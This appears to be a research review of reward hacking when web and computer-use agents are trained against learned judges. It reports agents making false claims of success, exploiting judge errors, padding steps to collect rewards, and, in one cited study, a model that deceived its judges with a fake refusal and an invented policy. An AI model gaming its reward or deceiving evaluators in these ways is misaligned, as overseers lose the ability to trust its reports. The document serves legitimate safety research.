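Real success gets the most reinforcement, but the agent can only choose whether to try, and trying gets less reward than average because 70% of attempts fail. The outcome then depends on whether the agent becomes good at the task before it learns to stop trying.

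A stricter judge isn't necessarily safer. If $b$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the honest strategy passes only 18.5% of the time, so false reports can win even if they fool the judge less often. Several of the 2026 judges that had high precision on web runs missed at least half of true successes. They would be safer only if they had also become much better at rejecting false reports.

The judge's reward is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it is higher for one of these two strategies while the other truly succeeds more often. Error rates that are the same for all behaviour don't make the reward hackable as long as $a + b$ is below 1, because they leave the ranking of strategies unchanged. Skalse and colleagues also proved that considering only near-optimal policies doesn't generally remove the problem, so a developer can't assume that it is limited to poor agents.

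### Why a test set can miss the problem

Suppose we test two judges on 1,000 runs recorded before training, 980 of them honest attempts and 20 false reports. The honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, and each judge rejects 20% of true successes.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed honest attempts passed | 5% | 15% |
| False reports passed | 45% | 15% |
| Accuracy on the test set | 89.8% | 83.5% |
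| Honest attempts passed, in total | 27.5% | 34.5% |

Judge A is more accurate, but training against it favours false reports. Training against judge B favours honest attempts, because judge B's errors don't depend on how the agent failed. Judge A's weakness barely affects its test accuracy, because false reports make up only 2% of the test set. If the agent switched entirely to false reports, the same judge's accuracy would fall to 55%.

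A developer could find the weakness by collecting many false reports and measuring the judge's error rate on them separately, but they would have to think of the behaviour first. Huang and colleagues ran into the same problem in maths, where training a judge made it more accurate on their test set but also led to hacking. Low accuracy can still be a warning sign. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

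### Hard tasks early in training

A judge's precision drops when the agent rarely succeeds, as with the weaker cereal agent. For a judge with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, precision is 80% when the agent succeeds half the time but only 31% when it succeeds 10% of the time. Early in training on a hard task, most rewarded runs are therefore failures.

This doesn't by itself teach the agent to fail. If the errors don't depend on behaviour, a success is four times as likely to pass as a failure in both cases, and $J$ is 0.6. But many updates will contain no useful information. With a 10% success rate, 43% of groups of eight runs contain no success. In 83% of those groups, the judge passes at least one run, so GRPO reinforces a failure. A rule with no false positives would give all eight runs zero, so the agent would learn nothing from them.

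If the judge's errors are random, the training updates they cause reinforce different failures each time and largely cancel out over many groups, but the updates add up if the judge tends to pass one particular kind of failure.

The break-even value is also lower on hard tasks. With the error rates from the false-report example, an honest strategy that succeeds 80% of the time passes 65% of the time. The pass rate falls to 12.5% for a strategy that succeeds 10% of the time, and to 5% for one that never succeeds. A weak trick that would be useless to a capable agent can therefore be the most rewarded behaviour for an inexperienced one. Starting with tasks the agent can often do would make such tricks less rewarding by comparison.

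### What reward models showed earlier

Researchers studied this problem long before they trained web agents against judges. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, described agents that prefer situations where a sensor error gives them maximum reward even though the true reward is small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can train against an imperfect learned reward before the model gets worse.

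Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and define the true reward. They used its preferences between pairs of replies to train smaller reward models, which served as the proxy. As a language model trained against the proxy, the true reward rose at first and then fell. This formula fitted the curve for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

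Here $d$ measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The true reward peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could move further before the true reward began to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the region past the peak, where the true reward strictly falls as the proxy reward rises.

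Random noise doesn't easily explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of any gain in the proxy is real on average, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This error depends on behaviour, as it does with false reports.

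In their experiments, a larger language model didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one. They caution that neither was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which limits what the result implies for current agents.

### Which errors do models learn to trigger?

An error that would raise the model's reward has no effect on training if the model never triggers it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect check of arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The two small models they trained started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% without the planted errors.

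| Planted error | What the models learned | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Nothing new | Slower |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | To answer in Chinese, or to confuse the language detector with repeated words | Slower |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | To give approximate answers | Stalls early |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | To add the word to mostly correct reasoning | Stalls early |
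| Accepts any reply containing "python" | To write code-like text and an arbitrary number | Collapses |

Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error, compared with 85.6% with the perfect check.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the differences to how common the triggering behaviour is before training and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. Common behaviour that accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse. If the behaviour accompanies correct answers, it spreads until nearly every reply passes, and the model has little left to learn from. Rare behaviour that accompanies wrong answers tends to disappear.

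The initial false positive rate poorly predicted how well training would go. When the researchers halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it, the check made fewer errors at the start. Training still went worse, because the reward now pushed the model consistently in one direction.

False reports by web agents look more like the "python" case. Agents already made them in the runs that Lù and colleagues recorded, so an agent wouldn't have to discover them during training, and it can make a false report instead of doing the work. A persuasive message at the end of an honest attempt would be closer to the "Certainly" case. The agent would keep trying, but the judge would pass more of its failures, so it would have less reason to improve.

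Judges can cause the same problem without planted errors. Plesner and colleagues trained a model on programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter judge that predicted whether its code would pass each test. The judge's reward rose while the score on real tests peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a final score of 0.87, close to the 0.88 reached when the reward came from running the tests. Each judge had only one training run, and chance can affect the result. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge with which 5 of 10 otherwise identical maths runs collapsed.

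Most of this evidence comes from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used Qwen. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of verification for agents, although developers such as Yang and colleagues have trained web agents against judges.

### Rules can have exploitable errors too

The same calculation applies to rule-based checks. False reports never pass the cereal task's order check, so it is far safer than the judge that accepted 45% of them. But if the check looks only for the right product code, an agent that orders every box in the category passes every time. No honest strategy can earn more than that, and the exploit would work even if the check had made no false positives on runs recorded before training. In τ-bench, an empty reply passes every airline task where the agent should refuse.

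Models have also learned to exploit rules during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where the model should find a general rule for sorting examples into classes, but the check tests only whether each example gets the right label. Trained models learned to list the labels instead, and one did so in up to 74% of hard tasks. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on hand-made rewards led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

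Other errors in rules do little harm because the model can't easily exploit them. One maths checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, but a model has to solve most of the problem to get that close. In another experiment in the review, incomplete programming tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points. Accuracy on new problems didn't suffer, and the model didn't learn to get more wrong programs past the tests over 800 training steps.

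A rule is therefore safer than a judge only if its exploitable errors are harder to trigger or earn the agent less reward. For example, an agent has to place at least some order to fool the order check, but it can fool a judge that accepts false reports by writing one sentence that claims success.

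## What happens when agents are trained against a judge?

Some agents trained against learned judges have become much better at web tasks, and in one case rule-based checks confirmed the improvement. Others mostly learned to get higher scores from the judge. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to measure success another way after training. Many use a second language model, which an agent may also have learned to fool.

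### Early gains

Qi and colleagues trained an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B against a judge that agreed with rule-based checks on about 80% of test runs. The agent's success rate on WebArena-Lite rose from 4.8% to 42.4%. That benchmark uses rule-based checks to score agents, so the agent couldn't have improved its score this much just by fooling the judge. The flaws that Zhu and colleagues found in WebArena's checks are far too small to explain the increase.

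This result seems to conflict with the experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left a model worse than before. Qi and colleagues' judge was no more accurate, yet their agent improved almost ninefold. Their system also generated new tasks from the agent's failures and tried to limit drift in its behaviour, so the improvement wasn't all due to the judge. Still, an agent can evidently learn a lot from a judge that misjudges about one run in five.

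In January 2026, Bai and colleagues reported a similar kind of gain on live websites. Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct from 26.2% to 42.9%, compared with 27.1% for an agent built on GPT-4o and 29.8% for one built on GPT-5-Thinking. None of the test websites appeared in training, so the agent can't have done well by memorising them, but it could still have learned a way of reporting results that works on any site. The tasks come with model-written rubrics instead of rule-based checks, so the 42.9% presumably depends on a model's verdicts too.

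### One agent, three judges

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues published the most direct comparison of judges on live websites. They first trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, to imitate 412 successful runs by a much larger model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks, over around 54,000 runs.

Software gave a score of 0 to runs that reached the step limit or ended without an answer, and −1 to runs that ended because of repeated formatting errors. GPT-4.1 judged the rest. Its prompt included the last three screenshots and an instruction to trust them over the agent's answer if the two conflicted.

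Yang and colleagues distilled their cheaper judge, which has 8 billion parameters, from GPT-4.1 by training it on GPT-4.1's verdicts on 12,500 runs and its reasons for them. The table shows the agent's success rate on three live-web benchmarks.

| Stage of training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
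| After reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| After reinforcement learning with the distilled judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

The agents trained against the two judges had almost the same average score, although one did about five points better on WebVoyager and the other about five points better on DeepShop. Both beat the much larger model whose runs they had first imitated, which averaged 62.3%.

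In a third training run, the judge was Qwen3-VL-8B without special training. The agent earned more reward than with the other two judges, but its evaluated success was much lower. Yang and colleagues call this clear reward hacking. The distilled judge has the same number of parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.

### Who measured success?

These results depend on GPT-4.1, which selected the successful runs that the agent first imitated, provided the reward in the main training run, and labelled the examples for the distilled judge. It also produced the evaluation curves used as evidence that the agent hacked Qwen3-VL-8B. Those curves show only that the agent learned behaviour that Qwen3-VL-8B accepted and GPT-4.1 rejected. If another agent had learned to fool GPT-4.1, the same curves would have shown steady improvement.

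The distilled judge's test has the same limit, because it measures agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than with true success. The judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 held-out runs from different stages of training. In a separate test against human labels, on web runs that Lù and colleagues collected, it had 72.8% precision and 72.5% recall, which implies that it passed about 10% of failed runs. Yang and colleagues regard these figures as a low estimate of its ability, because those runs lack the software messages that the judge normally reads.

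The success rates in the table are somewhat more independent, because the models that judged them had not provided rewards in training. Yang and colleagues followed each benchmark's usual scoring method, with GPT-4o as the judge for WebVoyager and DeepShop and o4-mini for Online-Mind2Web. Both models, like GPT-4.1, come from OpenAI, so they may share some of its weaknesses.

By a rough calculation, the evaluators' false positive rate would have to rise from 13% to about 50% for the observed success rate to go from 52.0% after imitation to 68.4% without any real improvement. This assumes that the evaluators started with the 83% recall and 13% false positive rate that the GPT-4o judge had on Lù and colleagues' runs, which would put the true success rate after imitation at about 56%.

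For a rise that large, the agent would need to have learned something that fools evaluators it never trained against. A smaller rise wouldn't be surprising, because Li found that judges pass stronger agents' failures more often than weaker agents' failures. Some of the 16-point gain may therefore come from failures that look more convincing.

People inspected 100 of the agents' failed runs on Online-Mind2Web. Blocked pages and other website problems accounted for 51 of them, and unclear tasks or mistaken judges for 9. Inspecting failed runs can reveal successes that the judge rejected, but finding failures that it passed requires inspecting the runs marked successful.

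### Problems that a good judge doesn't prevent

Yang and colleagues also varied how many times the agent learned from each batch of runs before collecting new ones. Two passes worked best. With three passes, the training reward stayed high while evaluated success peaked early and then declined. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent over-optimised because it was learning from runs that its current version might no longer produce.

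Another experiment replaced GRPO with a simpler method, in which the agent imitates the runs that the judge passes and ignores the rest. The agent's evaluated success fell steadily to below 30%, while the version trained with GRPO rose above 50%. With imitation, the agent copies the whole of any run that the judge wrongly passes, and it never learns from failed runs to avoid a bad habit. This may partly explain the decline, but it can't fully explain it, because Bai and colleagues got their gain with the same general method.

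In the imitation experiment, GPT-4.1 provided both the usual training reward and the evaluation. A trick that fooled GPT-4.1 on every kind of task should have raised both scores. Because the evaluation score fell, it seems more likely that the agent learned habits that suit the training tasks but don't transfer to new ones. A gap between training reward and evaluated success is a reason to look for reward hacking, but ordinary overfitting can produce the same gap.

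### Scoring every run twice

In July 2026, *SeekJudge* addressed the measurement problem by training agents on *OSWorld*, which has rule-based checks. Each agent was trained against either these rules or one of three learned judges, and both the judge and the rules scored every run. The paper calls this the first comparison between a benchmark's own rules and a learned judge that replaces them.

CUAJudge reads many screenshots at once, while OS-Themis uses several cooperating agents to criticise the run. SeekJudge first turns the run into a written timeline, then examines individual screenshots for missing evidence. It returns a graded score based partly on individual steps, whereas the other two only pass or fail a run.

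The researchers trained separate agents for the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and operating-system tasks. They did this with each of two starting models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows the average success rate on test tasks, as scored by the rules.

| Reward during training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 22.91% | 30.15% |
| SeekJudge | 27.99% | 31.63% |
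| CUAJudge | 24.50% | 25.11% |
| OS-Themis | 22.53% | 25.63% |

Agents trained with SeekJudge did better on the rule-scored test than agents trained with the rules. Their lead averaged 3.3 percentage points across the two models, with a standard error of 1.15. Most of the lead came from UI-TARS. On Qwen3-VL-8B it was 1.5 points, less than its standard error of about 1.6, calculated from the same noise estimate.

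The order was different on the training tasks. With Qwen3-VL-8B, agents trained on the rules averaged 56.2% and agents trained with SeekJudge averaged 48.9%, but much of what the agents learned from the rules didn't carry over to new tasks.

### How much of the rise was real?

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers also tracked how the pass rates changed over 75 training steps. The figures below are averages over the three kinds of task, in percentage points.

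| Reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the rules' pass rate | Rise the rules didn't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

About five-sixths of the improvement measured by CUAJudge wasn't real, according to the rules. A developer who saw only CUAJudge's verdicts would have thought it was by far the best judge to train against.

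This was also hard to see from CUAJudge's verdicts before training. At the start, CUAJudge passed 7.4 percentage points fewer runs than the rules did, so it looked strict. By the end, it passed 17.7 points more. Since the judge hadn't changed, the shift came from the agent, which had learned to produce more runs that CUAJudge accepted and the rules rejected, like the cereal agent that learns to stop at the cart.

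Tests on recorded runs wouldn't have singled out CUAJudge either. The next table shows how versions of the three judges did on the human-labelled web runs in Lù and colleagues' collection. The last column is Youden's index (recall minus the false positive rate), calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 74.2% | 79.2% | about 0.69 |
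| CUAJudge, with GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% | about 0.47 |
| OS-Themis, with Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1% | 42.4% | about 0.37 |

CUAJudge had slightly higher precision than the other two judges. Lù and colleagues recommend ranking judges by precision, but here precision didn't predict which judge would improve the agent most or which one the agent would exploit. Youden's index was better at predicting improvement, since SeekJudge had both the highest index and the best test results. The index can't predict exploitation, because it is based on the assumption that a judge's errors don't depend on what the agent does.

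OS-Themis shows why a small unconfirmed rise isn't enough to call a judge good. Its pass rate rose by only 7.9 points, of which 2.9 were unconfirmed. That is 37% of the rise, compared with 31% for SeekJudge. OS-Themis also rejects more than half of the successful web runs, and its pass rate at the start of training was 16.9 points lower than that of the rules. With so few passes, many groups of runs would have had no contrast for GRPO to learn from.

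The effect was even clearer with UI-TARS. Agents trained with OS-Themis averaged 17.6% on their training tasks according to the rules, while those trained with SeekJudge averaged 38.9%. An agent that learns very little also has less chance to learn how to exploit the judge.

### Are the rules a fair referee?

The rules can be wrong too, so a success they don't confirm isn't necessarily false. In a separate collection of about 1,000 runs, a GPT-5.5 coding agent acting as the judge disagreed with the rules on 71. A person who didn't know which verdict came from the judge agreed with it on 48 of them. This judge was stronger and far more expensive than those used in training.

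In Dong and colleagues' audit, 14% of the OSWorld runs that rules had scored as failures were successes. Here the rules scored roughly half of all training runs as failures, so if the same share applied, about 7% of all training runs would be successes that the rules missed. That could account for SeekJudge's 4.2 points but not for CUAJudge's 25.0.

The small number of tasks is a more serious limit on comparing test scores. Each kind of task had 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks. The test had 12 operating-system tasks, so consistently solving one more raises the score by 8.3 points. Each agent made 4,800 training runs, or 200 to 400 attempts per task. That is enough to learn the details of a few tasks, but it gives little evidence of what would happen when training on thousands.

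SeekJudge was also calibrated with data that a developer on the live web wouldn't have. Before training, the researchers used about 1,000 rule-labelled runs by the untrained agents to set how its detailed scores would combine into a reward. CUAJudge and OS-Themis got no such calibration. The researchers also trained UI-TARS on Impress with an uncalibrated version of SeekJudge. Test success was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% for the calibrated version and 30.4% for the rules. In this one setting, calibration helped, but SeekJudge beat the rules without it.

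The timing of the evaluation may also have favoured SeekJudge. Each test score is an average over five points during training, not the score at the end. Success with the rules was still rising steadily, so longer training might have changed the ranking. With CUAJudge and OS-Themis, test success was lower at step 75 than at step 15.

### When the second judge is fooled too

The OSWorld experiments could expose CUAJudge's errors because rules provided a second score. On the live web, the second score usually comes from another language model, and an experiment outside web tasks shows how such a check can fail.

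Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language models to answer general requests, such as to write an essay. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct, much as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done with a large reward model. They trained smaller judges to predict gpt-oss-120b's scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, and then used the predictions as the reward. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

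The models in training hacked every judge that scored immediately. They eventually earned close to the maximum reward from these judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

When models were trained against the best reasoning judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. Those scores were supposed to reveal deception, but the researchers read the replies and found that a model based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, the model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct and by an invented policy against writing essays about habits. The researchers found the same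 strategy in more than 100 replies that they inspected.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where it compares a model's replies with those of a baseline model. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Liu and colleagues revised gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to include warnings about such replies, but it still failed to detect them.

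The two other starting models, both from the Qwen family, didn't do as well on Arena-Hard-V2, so the deception doesn't always transfer this strongly.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training didn't predict the outcome. The agreement scores below use Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores during policy training |
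|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, scores immediately, given rubrics | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 8B, reasons, learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Eventually fell |
| 4B, reasons, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose, through deception |
| 8B, reasons, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose, through deception |

The third and fourth judges had almost the same agreement score but led to opposite results. The difference was that the fourth had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. A likely explanation is that it also picked up that model's weaknesses, so replies that fooled the fourth judge also fooled gpt-oss-120b.

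Yang and colleagues trained their distilled judge on GPT-4.1's outputs in much the same way, including its reasons, so GPT-4.1's agreement with the judge's rewards is weaker evidence that they were correct. The scores from GPT-4o and o4-mini are better evidence, but the Llama model's outputs also fooled a judge that it had never been trained against.

A web judge sees evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the shop's confirmation page, whereas an essay judge reads almost nothing but the essay. A web agent could still use the same methods to some extent in its closing message. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model against a judge that compared pairs of replies. The model learned to invent extra requirements that its own reply satisfied, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. A shopping agent might similarly write that the user only wanted the cereal left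 in the cart for review. A judge that carefully compared this message with the original request would reject it, but GPT-4.1 also had the original request in the writing test and still tended to accept the invented requirements.

### What separates stable training from hacked training?

The choice of judge clearly matters. Yang and colleagues trained the same agent with different judges, and training was stable with a distilled judge but led to reward hacking with another. It is less certain why the distilled judge was safer. It learned from runs that agents had made during online training, so its examples probably included many of the failures that a learning agent produces. Liu and colleagues trained their judges on far more examples, about 164,000, but deliberately used replies from models other than the ones the judges would later score.

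This would also help explain why special training made Huang and colleagues' maths judge easier to hack. No experiment here has tested this explanation by changing only the source of the judge's examples.

The judge must also recognise enough successes for honest attempts to earn more reward than false reports of success. CUAJudge and OS-Themis both rejected nearly half or more of the successful web runs. SeekJudge recognised many more successes at nearly the same precision.

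Giving the judge evidence that the agent didn't write probably also helps, but it isn't enough. Qwen3-VL-8B and CUAJudge both received screenshots, and agents still learned to exploit both judges.

Finally, training can look stable for a long time before hacking appears, so every stable result applies only to the amount of training that produced it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 of 1,200 steps and then shot up, apparently when the models discovered the deceptive strategy. By step 700, the judge had scored at least 700,000 replies, while Yang and colleagues' agent made about 54,000 runs and each agent in the SeekJudge experiments made 4,800. Replies to a single request and browsing runs aren't equivalent, so these counts can't be used to predict when a web agent would find a similar strategy.

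An agent also doesn't need to be more capable than the judge to fool it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 because training let it try many replies and keep what worked. All the agents in these experiments were about that size or smaller. A more capable agent could find ways to fool the judge sooner, but it would also complete more tasks properly, so fooling the judge would add less to its reward.

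## Is a judge of the whole run as easy to game as a judge of each step?

Agents can learn to exploit judges of whole runs, so learned outcome rewards share the weakness that led DeepSeek's developers to avoid learned rewards for reasoning. Step judges could still be easier to exploit, because they give many verdicts per run, often with less evidence, and an agent may be able to collect the same small reward repeatedly.

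### One verdict or thirty

Suppose an agent takes 30 useless steps and fails the cereal task. If a step judge passes 5% of useless steps at random, it passes at least one of them in 79% of such runs. The GPT-4o judge of whole web runs passed only 13% of failed runs. But wrongly passing a step usually adds less reward than wrongly passing a run. If each passed step adds 0.1 and a passed run adds 1, the step judge's errors add 0.15 to the agent's reward on average (30 × 0.05 × 0.1), and the whole-run judge's errors add 0.13.

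Random errors therefore do about the same harm under either judge in this example. The step judge becomes much worse when the agent finds a kind of step that always passes, because the agent can repeat it. Repeating such a step 30 times earns a reward of 3, compared with 1 for a trick that always fools the whole-run judge.

An agent can earn more by collecting step rewards without finishing the task than it would by doing the task. Suppose the step rewards are added to a reward of 1 for success. One agent buys the right box in 10 useful steps. Another scrolls up and down the search results for 30 steps, each of which looks plausible on its own, and buys nothing.

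| Reward | 10 useful steps and a success | 30 idle but plausible steps |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1.0 | 0 |
| Outcome + sum of step scores | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Outcome + average of step scores | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Adding up the step scores makes idling the better strategy even though the outcome reward is accurate. Summed scores led maths models to pad their answers in much the same way. Averaging removes the gain from length, since 300 idle steps have the same average as 30. *SeekJudge* averages its step scores for this reason.

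Another option is to give a bonus only the first time the agent reaches a milestone, such as the right category page. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that this stops rewards from accumulating but can still change which run gets the highest reward. An agent that reaches several milestones and then fails may score higher than one that completes the task without reaching them.

A model can also game an average of step scores. In the maths experiments of *ScalePRM* (2025), one reward gave 40% of its weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the solution. The model learned to split simple arithmetic into extra steps, which raised the share of steps that the judge marked correct. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later. A web agent could do the same. If each passed step earns 0.1 and the judge passes 6 of the agent's 10 steps, the average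 is 0.06, and 20 easy extra steps raise it to about 0.09. Extra steps can't raise the average above 0.1, but they could raise a sum of step rewards without limit.

### Step rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The developer gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ, that measures how promising the state is. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns

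$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting, γ is 1 and a step earns the rise in potential.

On the cereal task, the potential might be 0 at the start, 0.3 on the right category page, 0.7 with the right box in the cart, and 0 again once the run ends. Opening the category page earns 0.3, and adding the box earns 0.4. Placing the order earns 0.3, because the agent gets the outcome reward of 1 but loses the 0.7 of potential. The total is 1, the same as with the outcome reward alone. An agent that leaves the category page and comes back loses 0.3 and then regains it, so the detour doesn't change its total.

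This works for any route because the intermediate potentials cancel. Over a run of $H$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

when the final potential is zero. All runs at a task start from the same state, so shaping changes their totals by the same amount. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this for language-model agents whose final reward comes from a rubric. The potential can also depend on everything that has happened so far, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes, so a judge that reads the run up to the current step could supply it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) builds a potential from a language model's feedback in this way, and argues that anyone who trains on such feedback should either use this form or explain why not.

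Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added step reward may make a worse strategy optimal, unless we know more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of step rewards to this. In one, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for progress towards a goal, so it rode in a loop to keep collecting them.

A developer can easily lose the guarantee by forgetting to set the final potential to zero, which lets an agent that stops at the cart keep its 0.7. The final potential must also be zero when a run hits its step limit. Even then, the guarantee covers only which strategy is best, not whether training will find it. *HarnessMDP* doesn't test whether shaping helps, because its experiments set every potential to zero. With the usual form of GRPO, which gives every step in a run the same advantage, shaping would have no effect, because it adds the same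 constant to every run and GRPO subtracts the group's average.

A more basic problem with a learned outcome reward is that shaping preserves whichever strategy scores best under it, even if that strategy scores best only because of the judge's errors. If the whole-run judge mistakes the cart run for a purchase, that run earns a total of 1 with or without shaping. In the earlier example, where false reports passed 45% of the time and honest attempts 27.5%, shaping would leave false reports ahead by the same 17.5 percentage points. Shaping therefore protects a reliable outcome rule from a bad step judge, but it also prevents a good step judge from correcting a flawed outcome judge.

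### What each judge has to go on

A whole-run judge can see the results of the agent's actions, but a step judge may have to predict them. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains web agents with a step judge that scores actions the agent has not taken. The judge receives the request, the past actions and the current screenshot with the proposed click's target marked. It is instructed to imagine what the click would do before deciding whether the action is correct.

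Kim and colleagues found that their step judge, Web-Shepherd, often got such predictions wrong. For example, it gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the wanted information on the next screen. It also invented checklist items, such as using a filter on a site that had none. A whole-run judge could have checked what the scroll revealed. A step judge can do the same if it waits until the run is over, as SeekJudge does when it classifies each step from a written timeline of the whole run.

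However, more evidence can make a judge less precise. The SeekJudge researchers tested CUAJudge, running on Qwen3-VL-8B, on 123 runs where a single screenshot was enough to settle the verdict. They always included that screenshot and varied the number of others. As they added more screenshots from the same run, precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly. Adding images of meaningless noise had no such effect. The extra screenshots made the judge more likely to pass failed runs, so lengthening a run might help an agent fool a whole-run judge too. The experiment used recorded runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent would learn to exploit this.

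Both kinds of judge may also rely on the agent's own account. For a whole-run judge, the most dangerous part is usually the closing message, where the agent can claim success for the entire task in one sentence. A step judge may read an explanation of every action, which gives the agent more opportunities to mislead it. But each claim is smaller, such as that a certain box is the search field, and the judge can often check it against a marked screenshot.

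Developers can remove this text from either judge's input. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a whole-run judge that receives only the request and a video of the screen, without the agent's reasoning or actions. It judged 84.7% of test runs correctly.

Researchers disagree about which kind of reward is safer. Song and colleagues describe step judges as vulnerable to hacking and to errors that build up over a run. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) says step supervision may be harder to game, but warns that monitoring an agent's reasoning gives the agent new things to manipulate. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in their survey that an agent scored only on the final state can take bad shortcuts, which a step judge could penalise.

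### Are step verdicts less accurate?

SeekJudge tested both kinds of verdict on the same 278 runs, in which people had labelled every step. Its 9-billion-parameter judge had an F1 score of 74.2% on whole runs but only 38.0% on erroneous steps. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

These scores aren't directly comparable, because a high F1 is harder to reach when the thing being detected is rare. The first score measures how well the judge finds successful runs, which were roughly half of all runs, based on the published figures. The second measures how well it finds erroneous steps, which were only about 500 of some 5,000. A judge that passed every run would score about 69% on runs, and one that marked every step as an error would score about 18% on steps. Relative to these baselines, the step verdicts don't look worse.

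Error rates allow a fairer comparison because they don't depend on how common errors are. In this table, the 67% and the 19% follow directly from the published recall. The other figures are estimates based on recall, precision, and the approximate shares of successful runs and erroneous steps.

| | Whole runs | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bad ones the judge passed | about 41% | 67% |
| Good ones the judge rejected | 19% | about 5% |
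| Youden's index | about 0.40 | about 0.29 |

By this measure the judge is still worse at steps, though the gap is much smaller than the gap in F1 scores. It rarely rejects a good step but misses two-thirds of the bad ones. The researchers chose runs whose outcomes were hard to determine from the screenshots, which probably made the whole-run figures worse than usual. A larger version of the system, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, raised the F1 score on erroneous steps only to 45.7%.

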